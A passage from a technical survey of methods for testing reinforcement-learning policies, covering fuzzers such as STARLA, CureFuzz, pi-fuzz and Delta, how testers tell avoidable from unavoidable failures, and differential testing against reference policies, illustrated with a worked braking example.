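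STARLA combines two runs by finding a state in one that matches a state in the other, cutting both runs at that point and swapping the ends. It matches states by the policy's Q-values, which are the policy's estimates of the reward that each action will bring. With a bucket size of 1, STARLA rounds each Q-value up to a whole number, so a state with Q-values of 4.2 and 3.7 matches one with 4.9 and 3.1. A state with 5.1 and 3.1 matches neither, because 5.1 rounds up to 6, although its Q-values are much closer to the second state's than the first state's are.

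Each candidate gets three scores. The first is its cumulative reward, since a low reward may indicate trouble. The second is the average gap between the probabilities of the policy's two most likely actions, because a policy is easier to push into a different action when the gap is small. The third is the probability of a fault as predicted by a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. For Cart Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained this classifier on 2,111 runs, 1,500 from random tests and 611 from the policy's training. Its input includes only which groups of states occur in a run, not their order.

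The search therefore requires the Q-values and records from the policy's training, and it works only on policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. CureFuzz and quality-diversity search have none of these requirements.

Swapping the ends of two runs takes almost no computation, but the result may be a run that could never happen. STARLA groups states by the policy's estimates of future reward, and a faulty policy may give the same estimates for a safe state and a dangerous one. Splicing runs at those two states would create a physically impossible jump into danger. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore replay the final candidates in the simulator and keep only the failures that the policy reproduces.

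STARLA replays stored runs leniently. If the policy chooses a different action from the one in the stored run, STARLA gives it the stored state instead of the simulator's current one and checks whether it then chooses the stored action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two states are usually similar and that real sensors are imprecise. Still, some of the resulting failures depend on giving the policy a slightly inaccurate state, which is closer to an adversarial attack than to fuzzing.

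In Cart Pole, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of runs. In MountainCar, the figures were 466 and 390. These run counts leave out the 1,500 random runs that form STARLA's first population. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included them, STARLA's advantage fell from 32% to 25% in Cart Pole and from 19.5% to 11% in MountainCar. The search took an average of 89 minutes in Cart Pole and 65 minutes in MountainCar.

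Judging by the random tests, the Cart Pole policy failed in about a third of its runs and the MountainCar policy in about 13%. This made it easier to train the classifier than it would be with a well-trained policy, which might fail only a handful of times in a few thousand random runs. When failures are scarce, Zolfagharian and colleagues add failures from the policy's training, and sample the later stages more heavily because the policy was then closer to its final form. Whether failures from an unfinished policy predict those of a good one remains an open question, and the method depends on this most when failures are rare.

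### Several agents at once

The number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents in an environment. If a grid divides each agent's position into 10 cells, three agents can occupy 1,000 combinations of cells and ten agents can occupy 10 billion. A fuzzer that treats every new combination as new behaviour will keep finding more of them, even if they reveal little about the model. In Cooperative Navigation, CureFuzz covered more of the state space than the methods it was compared with, but it still reached only 0.059% of the cells in a grid with just five intervals per dimension.

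MASTest, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024, is a framework for testing such teams. According to Kang and colleagues, it uses a grid to simplify the states so that it can compare the agents' behaviour, and it takes the diversity of the team into account. Considering the team matters because a combination of actions can be new even when each agent's action is familiar. For example, two delivery robots may each have entered the same corridor many times, but never from opposite ends at the same moment.

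The grid can fail if its cells are the wrong size. Large cells may group a near miss with a collision, while small ones make the number of combinations explode again. A simple grid could also record one situation as six if it involves three identical robots, because they can fill the same three positions in six equivalent ways.

A crash is also harder to interpret when several agents are involved. The tester has only one policy to examine when a car hits a wall, but if two agents collide, either may have made the mistake, or both may have acted sensibly, expecting the other to give way. ARTS, an earlier method by Phan and colleagues, turns some of the agents into opponents to see how the rest cope. This can expose a team that relies too heavily on cooperation, but an opponent free to chase the others may also cause collisions that no teammate could have avoided.

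## Telling avoidable failures from unavoidable ones

A crash count is a poor measure of a policy if many of the starting states were unsolvable. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. It describes a test with 10,000 generated tasks in Lava, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal square without stepping on lava. An agent that planned its moves with a correct model of the game failed 6,815 tasks on average. A separate search program found no solution to any of those, so the agent had apparently made no mistakes. CureFuzz, which has no such check, reported an average of about 214,000 failures in the same game, and probably few of them were the agent's fault.

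Testers have four ways to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones: they can set rules that exclude impossible starting states, search for a safe run, find a second policy that succeeds from the same starting state, or compare the result with one from a harder starting state.

### Rules for valid starts

Rules need the least computation of the options because checking them doesn't require running a simulator. In AIProbe, Mehta and colleagues' tool, the tester writes a file that gives each attribute of the environment a permitted range. One range can depend on another attribute, so the agent's coordinates stay inside the grid whatever the grid's size. The tester can also mark quantities such as gravity as fixed.

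Such rules mostly guarantee that a start is well formed, not that it is solvable. All 10,000 Lava tasks obeyed the rules, but more than two thirds had no solution. Rules can also be too strict. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues use a fixed starting speed, which excludes a car standing still at the bottom of the valley. That start may well be solvable, since the car is meant to climb from there by swinging back and forth.

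The braking example has an exact rule, d > v(v−1)/2, but only because the best way to drive is obvious. Anyone who could write an exact rule for a harder task would probably not need a learned policy for it.

### Searching for a safe run

If a search finds a run that avoids the crash, the start is solvable. AIProbe's planner has the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's model of the world. It estimates how many actions separate the current state from the goal, tries random sequences of that length in the simulator, and continues from wherever they end. If a sequence enters a forbidden state, the planner backs up a step. If this fails, it runs a breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones.

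Finding a safe run shows that a failure was avoidable, but a failed search may only mean that the program ran out of time. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, AIProbe classed about 1,375 of 10,000 tasks as solvable and 933 as unsolvable. That leaves more than 7,000 unaccounted for, perhaps because the search was limited to an hour and a half per task.

Unlike a driver, a search can also restart the simulator and try again. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the search can find that braking before the child is visible prevents the crash. The crash then counts as avoidable, but a policy that relies on the car's cameras could have avoided it only by luck or by driving slowly past every parked van.

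Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use search both to choose the starting states for tests and to check that success is possible from them. They tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. Their depth-first search follows one sequence of actions as far as it can, backs up when Mario dies, and tries another action, until it reaches the end of the level. Every state along the successful run is solvable, because the rest of the run shows how to finish. The states where the search had to back up, which they call boundary states, are especially useful as tests because the player can still succeed from there, but a wrong action can make failure certain.

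At speed 4 in the braking example, the boundary states are d = 7, 8, 9 and 10. Braking is safe from all four, but keeping speed for one more step makes a crash unavoidable. The rule of thumb brakes when d is at most 2v, so it brakes at 7 and 8 but keeps its speed at 9 and 10. Testing these four states would therefore expose the fault twice.

Tappler and colleagues placed each agent in the boundary states, let it play for 40 steps, and repeated each test ten times. An agent with only two moves, running and jumping to the right, failed 10% of the tests. An agent with a larger set of moves failed about 38%. The search used only the two moves that both agents had, so the second agent could have followed the path it found. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training took days on a cluster.

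Some of their other tests are less conclusive. They vary the approach to a boundary state by trying every combination of k actions just before it. They discard a test if the actions themselves always end the game. But the actions can also leave Mario alive with no way to avoid dying, for instance in mid-air over a pit, and then the agent's failure is not evidence against it.

Random outcomes make searching harder, because the program has to repeat each action to see what might follow. If the rarest outcome has probability p, then

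n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions reveal it with probability c. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, n is 22. But that is the confidence for one outcome of one action. If a run involves 20 actions that each have an outcome this rare, the chance of seeing all 20 outcomes is only about one in eight.

### Staying close to the policy

Jain and colleagues look for a safe policy that departs from the policy under test at most r times in any run. If r = 1 is enough, changing one decision per run would have avoided the failure. Knowing this is much more useful to a developer than knowing that an entirely different policy is safe.

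In the braking example, the policy crashes from (9, 4), but one departure from the policy is enough to avoid the crash. If the car brakes at the first step instead of keeping its speed, it reaches (6, 3), and from there the policy stops it two units from the wall. Avoiding the crash from (13, 5) takes two departures, because braking at once takes the car to (9, 4), where the policy again keeps its speed and has to be overruled a second time. A tester who allowed only one departure would miss this bug.

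Jain and colleagues expected the limit to make the search faster. They tested it on sliding puzzles, simple control tasks and a truck that must not run off the end of a line, among others. The search with no limit on r confirmed most bugs in a fraction of a second. The versions with r = 1 and r = 2 were no more efficient at confirming bugs and found far fewer. This is because the unlimited search often finds a loop in which the agent can stay safe for ever. A departure inside a loop recurs on every round, so any finite limit rules out that loop. The limit did help when there was no safe alternative to find, because the search had fewer options to exclude.

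The unlimited search also identified at least one faulty action in 86% of the unsafe runs, usually exactly one.

Jain and colleagues' method can be this fast because it checks only for safety, whereas Steinmetz and colleagues had shown that recognising a bug can be as hard as optimal planning. An agent that goes round in circles for ever counts as safe, so some of the failures that Jain and colleagues call avoidable may be avoidable only by giving up the task. Their method also needs a formal model that lists every possible outcome of every action, which testers rarely have for a large driving simulator.

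### A second policy that succeeds

A tester without such a model can run a reference policy from the same start. Kang and colleagues do this in their 2026 benchmark of fuzzers, counting a crash only if an independently trained "validation policy" completes the task from the start that crashed the policy under test. For each task, they used the policy that failed least often on random starts as the validation policy.

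| Task | Policy under test: failures on random starts | Validation policy: failures on random starts |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

If the environment behaves the same way in both runs and the second policy succeeds, the crash was avoidable. In CARLA, other vehicles choose directions at random, so the second policy may have succeeded only because it met easier traffic.

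The check discards real faults whenever the start is solvable but both policies fail. The CARLA figures give a rough idea of how often that could happen. If the validation policy failed only where the policy under test also failed, the check would discard 2.5/7.2, or 35%, of the crashes from random starts. If the two policies failed independently, it would discard only 2.5% of them. Some of the discarded starts would be unsolvable, so each figure overstates the loss of real faults. The failures are unlikely to be independent because, as with Knight and Leveson's programs, what is difficult for one is often difficult for another. Fuzzers also search for difficult starts, so the validation policy probably fails on more than 2.5% of the starts they produce.

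A measured rate of 0% doesn't rule out shared faults either. If it comes from 1,000 random starts, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and a fuzzer might concentrate on the starts in that 0.3%.

The check misses faults that the two policies share, such as a kind of junction that neither handled well in training. This matters less for Kang and colleagues, who want to compare fuzzers and apply the same check to all of them, although it penalises a fuzzer that specialises in very hard starts. For someone deciding whether a car is safe to sell, the shared faults may be the most important, because replacing one policy with the other would not remove them.

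### Comparing a start with a harder one

Metamorphic testing needs neither a search nor a second policy. It relies on a metamorphic relation, a known relation between the correct results for two related inputs. For example, the sine of an angle x equals the sine of 180° − x. If a program gives different results for the two, at least one is wrong, and the tester does not have to know the correct value. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a framework for testing policies, defines the general form as

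rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

If the inputs x and y are related by rᵢ, the program's outputs P(x) and P(y) must be related by rₒ.

Earlier metamorphic tests for driving used relations between single actions, such as slowing down by 25% in rain. Writing such a rule requires knowing how to drive well. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, need to know only which of two starting states is easier. A relaxation changes a starting state in a way that makes the task no harder, such as removing an obstacle or postponing a deadline. If the policy succeeds from a starting state but fails from a relaxed version of it, the failure was avoidable. Their tool, π-fuzz, searches for such pairs.

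In the braking example, the crash from d = 9 at speed 4 is avoidable, because the policy stops safely from d = 8 at the same speed.

| After step | d = 8, policy under test | d = 9, policy under test | d = 9, same actions as from d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v = 4, d = 8 | v = 4, d = 9 | v = 4, d = 9 |
| 1 | v = 3, d = 5 | v = 4, d = 5 | v = 3, d = 6 |
| 2 | v = 2, d = 3 | v = 3, d = 2 | v = 2, d = 4 |
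| 3 | v = 1, d = 2 | v = 2, d = 0: crash | v = 1, d = 3 |
| 4 | v = 0, d = 2: stopped | | v = 0, d = 3: stopped |

The tester does not need the formula for solvable starts here, only the fact that an extra unit of road cannot make a solvable start unsolvable. As the last column shows, if one car starts a unit further back than another and takes the same actions, it is one unit further from the wall after every step. It therefore cannot reach the wall if the other car never does.

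The same argument proves the general case for deterministic tasks. Suppose the policy under test succeeds from a start s but fails from t, a relaxed version of s. Its success shows that s is solvable. Relaxing a solvable start cannot make it unsolvable, so some policy succeeds from t. The tested policy's failure from t was therefore avoidable.

### When a relaxation is valid

The proof holds only if the change makes the task no harder, which depends on what counts as a failure. If the car also had to reach the wall within three steps, starting further back would no longer be a relaxation.

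Whether a relaxation is valid also depends on how the surroundings respond to it. In Highway, one of the three games that Eniser and colleagues use, a car drives along a two-lane road, and their relaxation removes a car ahead of it. This is valid because the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so the driver can repeat the actions that worked in heavier traffic. In a simulator where cars react to one another, removing a slow car could let a faster one through and cause a new collision.

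The argument from repeated actions does not strictly cover the other two games. In Lunar Lander, the relaxation lowers the ground, so a lander that repeated its earlier actions would still be in the air when they ran out, and would have to land from there. In BipedalWalker, the relaxation smooths the terrain, but steps that worked on rough ground could then trip the robot. Both changes very probably make the task easier for a competent policy, but that is a judgement about the games, not a proof.

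Even a valid relaxation can't show that a failure was avoidable if the policy also fails from the harder start. In the braking example, the policy crashes from every start at speed 5 or more, so moving the wall closer or raising the speed never produces a success. The table applies three checks to four avoidable crashes. The second policy brakes when d is at most 2v + 1.

| Start (d, v) | A harder start that the policy solves | A safe run with one departure | The second policy succeeds |
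|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 4) | Yes, (8, 4) | Yes | Yes |
| (10, 4) | Yes, (8, 4) | Yes | No |
| (11, 5) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (13, 5) | No | No | No |

The start (10, 4) also shows why the size of the change matters. Moving the wall one unit closer gives (9, 4), where the policy also crashes, and moving it four units closer gives (6, 4), which is unsolvable. Only changes of two or three units reveal that the crash at (10, 4) was avoidable. Eniser and colleagues recommend small changes because the policy is unlikely to solve a much harder start after failing on an easier one.

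### Random outcomes

When outcomes are random, one success from s and one failure from t prove nothing, because the policy may have been lucky the first time. The comparison has to be between probabilities. Let F(s) be the probability that the policy under test fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. Eniser and colleagues call t a relaxation of s if, for every policy from s, there is a policy from t that succeeds under all the random events under which the first one succeeds. It follows that F*(t) ≤ F*(s). If the policy under test fails more often from t than from s, then

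F(t) > F(s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t).

So some policy fails from t less often than the one under test, and t is a bug.

The tester can only estimate these probabilities. Eniser and colleagues run the policy 50 times from each start and report a bug as soon as any of up to 500 harder versions has a lower estimated failure probability. This can cause false alarms. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time from every start, and the estimate for t is correct, at 5 failures in 50 runs. If the runs are independent, each harder version has a 43% chance of showing fewer than 5 failures by luck, and at least one of ten almost certainly will. Eniser and colleagues considered 50 runs reasonable after limited experiments and left proper confidence bounds to future work.

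A quicker method fixes the random events in advance, so each start gives a single run. If the policy fails under those events and another policy would succeed, Eniser and colleagues call the failure a seed-bug. "Seed" here means the number that fixes the simulator's random draws, not a member of a corpus. A seed-bug is not always a real bug. Suppose an obstacle blocks the left lane in 1% of runs and the right lane in 10%, and a driver has to choose before seeing either. Left is the correct choice, but if only the left lane is blocked, the failure still counts as a seed-bug because a driver who chose right would have got through.

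Researchers also disagree about what "avoidable" means when outcomes are random. For example, the best policy might crash in 1% of runs from a given starting state, while the policy under test crashes in 90%. This is a bug under Eniser and colleagues' definition but not under Jain and colleagues', because no policy can guarantee safety from that state. Tappler and colleagues exclude only states from which every policy is certain to fail, so they would keep this one and report how often the agent failed.

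### What π-fuzz found

π-fuzz collects its test states by walking through the simulator. It begins at a random initial state or one it has already collected, takes a random number of steps, and keeps the state it reaches if this is far enough from all the others. Most walks use random actions, but a fifth follow the policy's own action probabilities. If the policy fails from a collected state, the tool tries up to 500 harder versions and looks for one that the policy solves.

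Eniser and colleagues tested one trained policy in each game, with eight runs of up to 24 hours. π-fuzz, using the quicker method, confirmed an average of 71.2 avoidable failures in Highway, 59.1 in Lunar Lander and 13.3 in BipedalWalker.

Highway is simple enough for an exact check, which found 79.8 seed-bugs among the same test states. The relaxations caught 89% of them. A rule that the policy should choose the same first action after a relaxation caught only 40.3. When Eniser and colleagues estimated failure probabilities instead, π-fuzz reported 553.2 bugs and the exact method 588.7. The totals are close, but the two methods may not have flagged the same states. Highway is also a small game that the researchers wrote themselves, so the success rate may be lower elsewhere.

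In Lunar Lander, a search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. A fuzzer that counted every crash as a fault would therefore have reported at least twice as many faults as there were avoidable failures. In the same environment, 98% of the seed-bugs that π-fuzz reported also passed the test with 50 runs per start.

The number of bugs found in Lunar Lander depended heavily on the choice of test states. It fell from 59.1 to 22.5 without walks that followed the policy, probably because random actions soon put the lander in states it could not recover from. Dropping the requirement that states be far apart raised the number to 336.2, but the bugs were closer together, so many may have been repeats.

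π-fuzz can also work in the other direction. When the policy passes a test, the tool tries up to 500 easier versions and reports every failure. Eniser and colleagues found thousands of bugs in total, many of them in this way. Each is an avoidable failure, but hundreds of small variations on a single start could easily share one cause.

In *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, Enişer (2025) later extended the approach to statements that compare any fixed number of runs. Enişer also built NOMOS, a language for testing such statements on other models, including speech recognisers and programs that translate code.

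### Deriving relaxations automatically

π-fuzz requires someone to design its relaxations by hand for each game. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives them automatically for classical planning, where each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and a state is a list of variables with finitely many values. A typical task is to deliver packages with a fleet of trucks at the lowest cost. A state is a bug if the policy, starting from there, reaches the goal at more than the lowest possible cost or fails to reach a goal it could have reached.

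Their program computes a number D(s, t) for pairs of states. If h*(s) is the cost of the cheapest plan from s, then

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t).

If D is 3, the cost of t is at least 3 lower than that of s, and if D is −2, it is at most 2 higher. To compute D, the program splits the variables into groups, finds a bound for each group by comparing which actions are possible and where they lead, and adds the bounds. It does most of this work once, before testing begins.

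Let c(s) be the cost of the policy's own plan from s. If the policy reaches the goal from s, then t is a bug whenever

c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t).

This holds because h*(s) − h*(t) is at least as large as D(s, t). Replacing D(s, t) with h*(s) − h*(t) and rearranging gives c(t) − h*(t) > c(s) − h*(s). The right-hand side is the amount the policy wastes from s, which cannot be negative, so the policy wastes something from t. For example, if the policy's plans cost 10 from s and 15 from t, and D(s, t) = −2, the cheapest plan from t costs at most 12, so the policy wastes at least 3. π-fuzz could not use this pair, because t might be harder than s.

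Eisenhut and colleagues built two kinds of oracle on this. State morphing, the one closer to π-fuzz, changes one variable of the test state and runs the policy from up to ten such variants. Bound maintenance stores the lowest known cost for every state tested so far. Whenever it finds a cheaper plan for one state, it uses D to lower the bounds for the others, and reports any state whose bound falls below the cost of the policy's plan. It can also use plans from a short search.

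They compared these oracles with ordinary search on neural-network policies for nine kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of test states that each oracle identified as bugs for six of the nine. "Search alone" tries to improve the policy's plan, or looks for a new plan if the policy has none.

| Task | Search alone | State morphing | Bounds without search | Bounds with short search | Bounds combined with full search |
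|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 84.1 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 54.5 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 35.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 |
| MBlocks | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Floortile | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

The direct counterpart of π-fuzz alone did worse than search in all six tasks. Eisenhut and colleagues attribute this partly to their policies, which ran so slowly that comparing a state with more than ten variants took too long. The combination with full search found the most bugs or tied for the most, but it beat search alone by at most 3.6 percentage points in these six tasks.

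The larger benefit was speed. In Transport and two other kinds of task, search eventually found more bugs but took over half an hour to catch up with the bounds and short search. The combination suits a developer who wants a few bugs to work on quickly. It does not help with a task like driving in CARLA, because the program needs a complete description of every action, and Eisenhut and colleagues leave random outcomes to future work.

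Later work extends the idea. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies metamorphic testing to agents that act through a physical or simulated body. *On Picking Good Policies*, by Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, uses policy testing during training to help choose between policies.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) also uses a second policy, but does not require it to complete the task by itself. A policy that never reaches the goal may still handle part of the route better than the policy under test, so the oracle can switch between policies at any point in a run. It was competitive with the best existing oracles on its own, and did better than all of them when combined with others. Switching could catch some of the real faults that Kang and colleagues' check discards,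 because two policies that both fail from the same start may fail at different points along the way.

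## Differential testing of policies

Testers can use a second policy to confirm that a crash was avoidable, and also to find suboptimal behavior that doesn't cause a crash. When the policy under test completes its task, a reference policy that gets more reward from the same starting state may be the only evidence that it could have done better. The strength of that evidence depends on what the tester compares.

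### What a difference between two runs proves

In the braking example, the policy under test waits to brake until d is at most 2v. If the reference policy brakes when d is at most 3v, then from d = 12 at speed 4 it brakes immediately, earlier than the policy under test.

| After step | Policy under test | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v = 4, d = 12 | v = 4, d = 12 |
| 1 | v = 4, d = 8 | v = 3, d = 9 |
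| 2 | v = 3, d = 5 | v = 2, d = 7 |
| 3 | v = 2, d = 3 | v = 2, d = 5 |
| 4 | v = 1, d = 2 | v = 1, d = 4 |
| 5 | v = 0, d = 2: stopped | v = 1, d = 3 |
| 6 | | v = 0, d = 3: stopped |

Two driving policies start in the same state and choose different first actions, both acceptable. After that, the two runs share no states, so comparing their later actions step by step is meaningless. This divergence shows only that the policies drive differently. A comparison of crashes finds no difference because both cars stop safely.

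Cumulative reward distinguishes the runs, but which policy scores higher depends on the reward function. If the reward is the number of units left in front of the car, the reference policy scores higher, 3 to 2. If each step subtracts one point, the policy under test scores higher because it stops one step sooner.

| What the tester compares | What a difference proves in a deterministic environment |
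|---|---|
| Actions in the same state | Nothing about faults, since both actions may be right |
| Visited states | The policies behave differently |
| Crash or no crash | The crash was avoidable |
| Cumulative reward | The policy with less reward is not optimal from this start, by this reward function |

The last row follows from the definition of an optimal policy. If R* is the highest reward any policy can earn from the start, then R* is at least the reference policy's reward. When the tested policy earns less than the reference policy, it therefore earns less than R* and is not optimal, which the tester can establish without knowing R*. An equal or lower reward for the reference policy doesn't show whether the tested policy is optimal, because both policies may be far from R*.

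The reference does not have to be a policy. Tappler and colleagues tested a Super Mario Bros. agent by using recorded fuzz runs to bring it into many unfamiliar states, then comparing its average performance from those states with that of the fuzz runs.

### Steering two policies into the same danger

Ordinary starts may rarely lead to the situations where two policies differ most. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes a differential test that first steers both policies into a chosen region of the state space. The steering relies on a learned model of the environment. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, build the model with a method called CASTLE:

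1. Record runs of an existing policy (2,500 in their experiments).
2. If a state consists of many numbers, reduce it to a few from which a simple classifier can still predict the policy's action.
3. Group similar states into clusters.
4. Arrange the recorded sequences of clusters and actions in a tree, then merge nodes whose futures are statistically alike. This gives a small MDP.
5. Compute the policy that is most likely to reach a chosen goal in this MDP. Run it in the real environment, add the new runs to the record and build the model again.

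The clusters are necessary because a state made of real numbers almost never occurs twice. The models had between 213 and 1,122 states with clustering, and would have had between 210,000 and 560,000 without it.

Muškardin chose the ten most important clusters in each task for testing. The importance of a state is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value of its actions, so it is large where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected return. A cluster's importance is the sum of state importance over all visits to it in 1,000 runs. In each test, a steering policy computed from the model takes control until the run reaches the cluster, and then one of the two policies under test takes over. The policies take turns, with up to 8,000 tests per cluster.

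Some clusters may contain states from which every policy fails. Comparing failure rates accounts for this, because unavoidable failures affect both policies alike. The same steering policy brings both policies to the cluster, so they start from the same mix of states, though not from identical states. Errors in the learned model do not affect the verdict, because the tests run in the real environment. At worst, these errors keep the steering policy from reaching the cluster, and the test is inconclusive.

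Muškardin compared publicly available policies trained with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO. In Lunar Lander, DQN's average reward was 280 and PPO's was 283, but their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, with PPO failing more often in all eight. In Cartpole, both policies had perfect scores of 200, but their failure rates differed significantly in six clusters, with DQN failing more often in all six.

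The significance test is too lenient because the algorithm checks for a difference after every run and stops as soon as it finds one at the 5% level. In a standard test with normally distributed data, checking ten times at even intervals raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence of a real difference. If the clusters were independent and all the differences were due to chance, all eight would favour the same policy less than 1% of the time, and all six about 3% of the time.

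The method requires a fixed list of actions and the Q-values of at least one policy. Muškardin took the Q-values from the DQN policy in each pair. This could have biased the choice of clusters for or against DQN, but each algorithm did worse in one of the two tasks.

### Training a challenger on the policy's own runs

Muškardin could download a second good policy for each task. For a new task, a developer may have only one policy, and training another from scratch can take weeks. *Learning from the Test* (He et al.) presents Delta, a tool that trains a reference policy, called the challenger, from data the tester already has.

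Delta first runs CureFuzz to look for crashes and stores every state, action, reward and next state. It then trains the challenger on these records by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of data without running the simulator. He and colleagues tried three algorithms:

- Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the recorded actions.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) estimates the future reward of each action and prefers high estimates, but only among actions similar to those in the data.
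- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) also estimates future reward, but lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

BCQ and CQL need these restraints because an offline learner cannot try an action to find out whether its estimate is too optimistic.

A policy trained on another policy's runs can outperform the original. In the braking example, the policy under test brakes at once from (8, 4) and stops safely, but keeps its speed from (9, 4) and crashes. A learner that treats 8 and 9 units as similar may conclude that it should brake at 9 too. He et al. give a similar explanation for larger tasks, where the challenger can combine good parts of different runs.

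Delta then fuzzes both policies together. It picks a seed, mutates it, runs both policies from the mutated start and reports an optimality bug if

R_challenger > R_test + δ.

The tester can choose the threshold δ, but He and colleagues set it to 0 in all their experiments.

### How Delta chooses its starts

The energy of a seed combines three measures:

E = αD + βA + λ(1 − I).

D is the novelty of the tested policy's run, measured by CureFuzz's prediction error. A is the regret, exp(R_challenger − R_test), which is above 1 exactly when the challenger earns more reward. I is the overlap between the two runs, the share of regions visited by the tested policy that the challenger also visited. The constants α, β and λ set the weights. Delta adds a mutant to the corpus if its novelty is above the corpus average, its regret is above 1, or its overlap is below average.

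Because of the exponential, regret can far outweigh the other two terms. Suppose the reward in the braking example is again the number of units left, or −10 for a crash, and the 3v policy is the challenger. The reward gap from (12, 4) is 1, so A is about 2.7. From (9, 4), the challenger stops with 3 units left and the policy under test crashes, so the gap is 13 and A is about 442,000. With equal weights, a fuzzer with these two seeds would almost never pick (12, 4).

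In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns about 3,200 points per run, so an early fall could produce a gap of over 1,000. Because exp(1,000) is too large for an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number, an implementation has to rescale the rewards or limit the exponent. The published formula includes neither step.

To measure overlap, Delta gives each state a short binary code. It draws k random planes through the origin of the state space and records which side of each plane the state is on. These planes separate states by direction rather than distance, although He et al. say that nearby states tend to share a code and distant ones do not. In the braking example, (8, 4) and (2, 1) lie on the same line from the origin, so they always get the same code even though one car is moving four times as fast. This problem matters less when the state variables take both positive and negative values around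 zero, as joint angles and velocities often do.

### What Delta found

He and colleagues tested one policy in each of five environments. CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot are small control tasks. In Acrobot, the policy swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. Hopper and Walker2D simulate robots with one and two legs. For each environment, they ran CureFuzz five times, for two hours each time, and trained three challengers on the records from each run, making 75 challengers in all. They fuzzed each challenger against the policy for another two hours. The table gives averages over five runs.

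| Environment | Mean reward, policy under test | Mean reward, BCQ challenger | Bugs with BC | Bugs with BCQ | Bugs with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 79 | 106 | 84 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 1,243 | 3,752 | 2,144 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 2,900 | 5,450 | 4,811 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,232 | 1,739 | 875 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,251 | 1,543 | 779 |

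BCQ found the most bugs in every environment, an average of 2,518 each, though MountainCar and Acrobot account for 73% of the total. A challenger can expose bugs without being the better policy overall. In Acrobot, the BCQ challenger was slightly worse on average than the policy under test but still beat it from 5,450 starts. CQL challengers had the highest average reward in CartPole and MountainCar but found fewer bugs there than BCQ. He et al. conclude that the qualities that earn the most reward may differ from those that expose the most bugs.

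They then gave the same BCQ challengers to three fuzzers designed to find crashes: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and GMT, the diffusion-model method of Li and colleagues. The last three columns show the results of removing one term from Delta's energy.

| Environment | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | GMT | Delta | Without novelty | Without regret | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 54 | 72 | 61 | 106 | 94 | 75 | 68 |
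| MountainCar | 1,854 | 1,959 | 740 | 3,752 | 2,373 | 2,328 | 2,509 |
| Acrobot | 3,869 | 2,557 | 1,851 | 5,450 | 2,963 | 2,238 | 2,532 |
| Hopper | 674 | 815 | 1,261 | 1,739 | 1,465 | 1,410 | 1,419 |
| Walker2D | 599 | 839 | 1,150 | 1,543 | 1,252 | 1,009 | 1,147 |

Delta found on average 50% more bugs than the best of the three other fuzzers in each environment. Much of this lead seems to come from regret, which Delta uses to identify where the challenger is already ahead. The other fuzzers look for crashes, so they had no such guidance. Without regret, Delta did slightly better than the best of them in CartPole, MountainCar and Hopper, and worse in Acrobot and Walker2D. The comparison by He and colleagues did not include random starts, so it does not show how many bugs a tester would find with no guidance.

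Removing regret lowered the count most in every environment except CartPole, where removing overlap lowered it more, but the differences between the three reduced versions are often within the margin of error. Novelty matters more for variety. He and colleagues divided the starts into a grid and counted the cells that contained a bug. In CartPole, removing novelty reduced the number of these cells from 81 to 39.

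### How many of the bugs matter

In a deterministic environment, every bug that Delta reports is a real case of suboptimal behaviour by the chosen measure. But with δ = 0, any shortfall against the challenger counts as a bug, however small. MountainCar deducts one point per step, so a policy that reaches the hilltop in 129 steps has a bug if the challenger needs 128. In Hopper, a shortfall of a hundredth of a point out of 3,200 would count. Few trained policies are exactly optimal from any start, so the number of bugs partly reflects how many starts the fuzzer had time to test.

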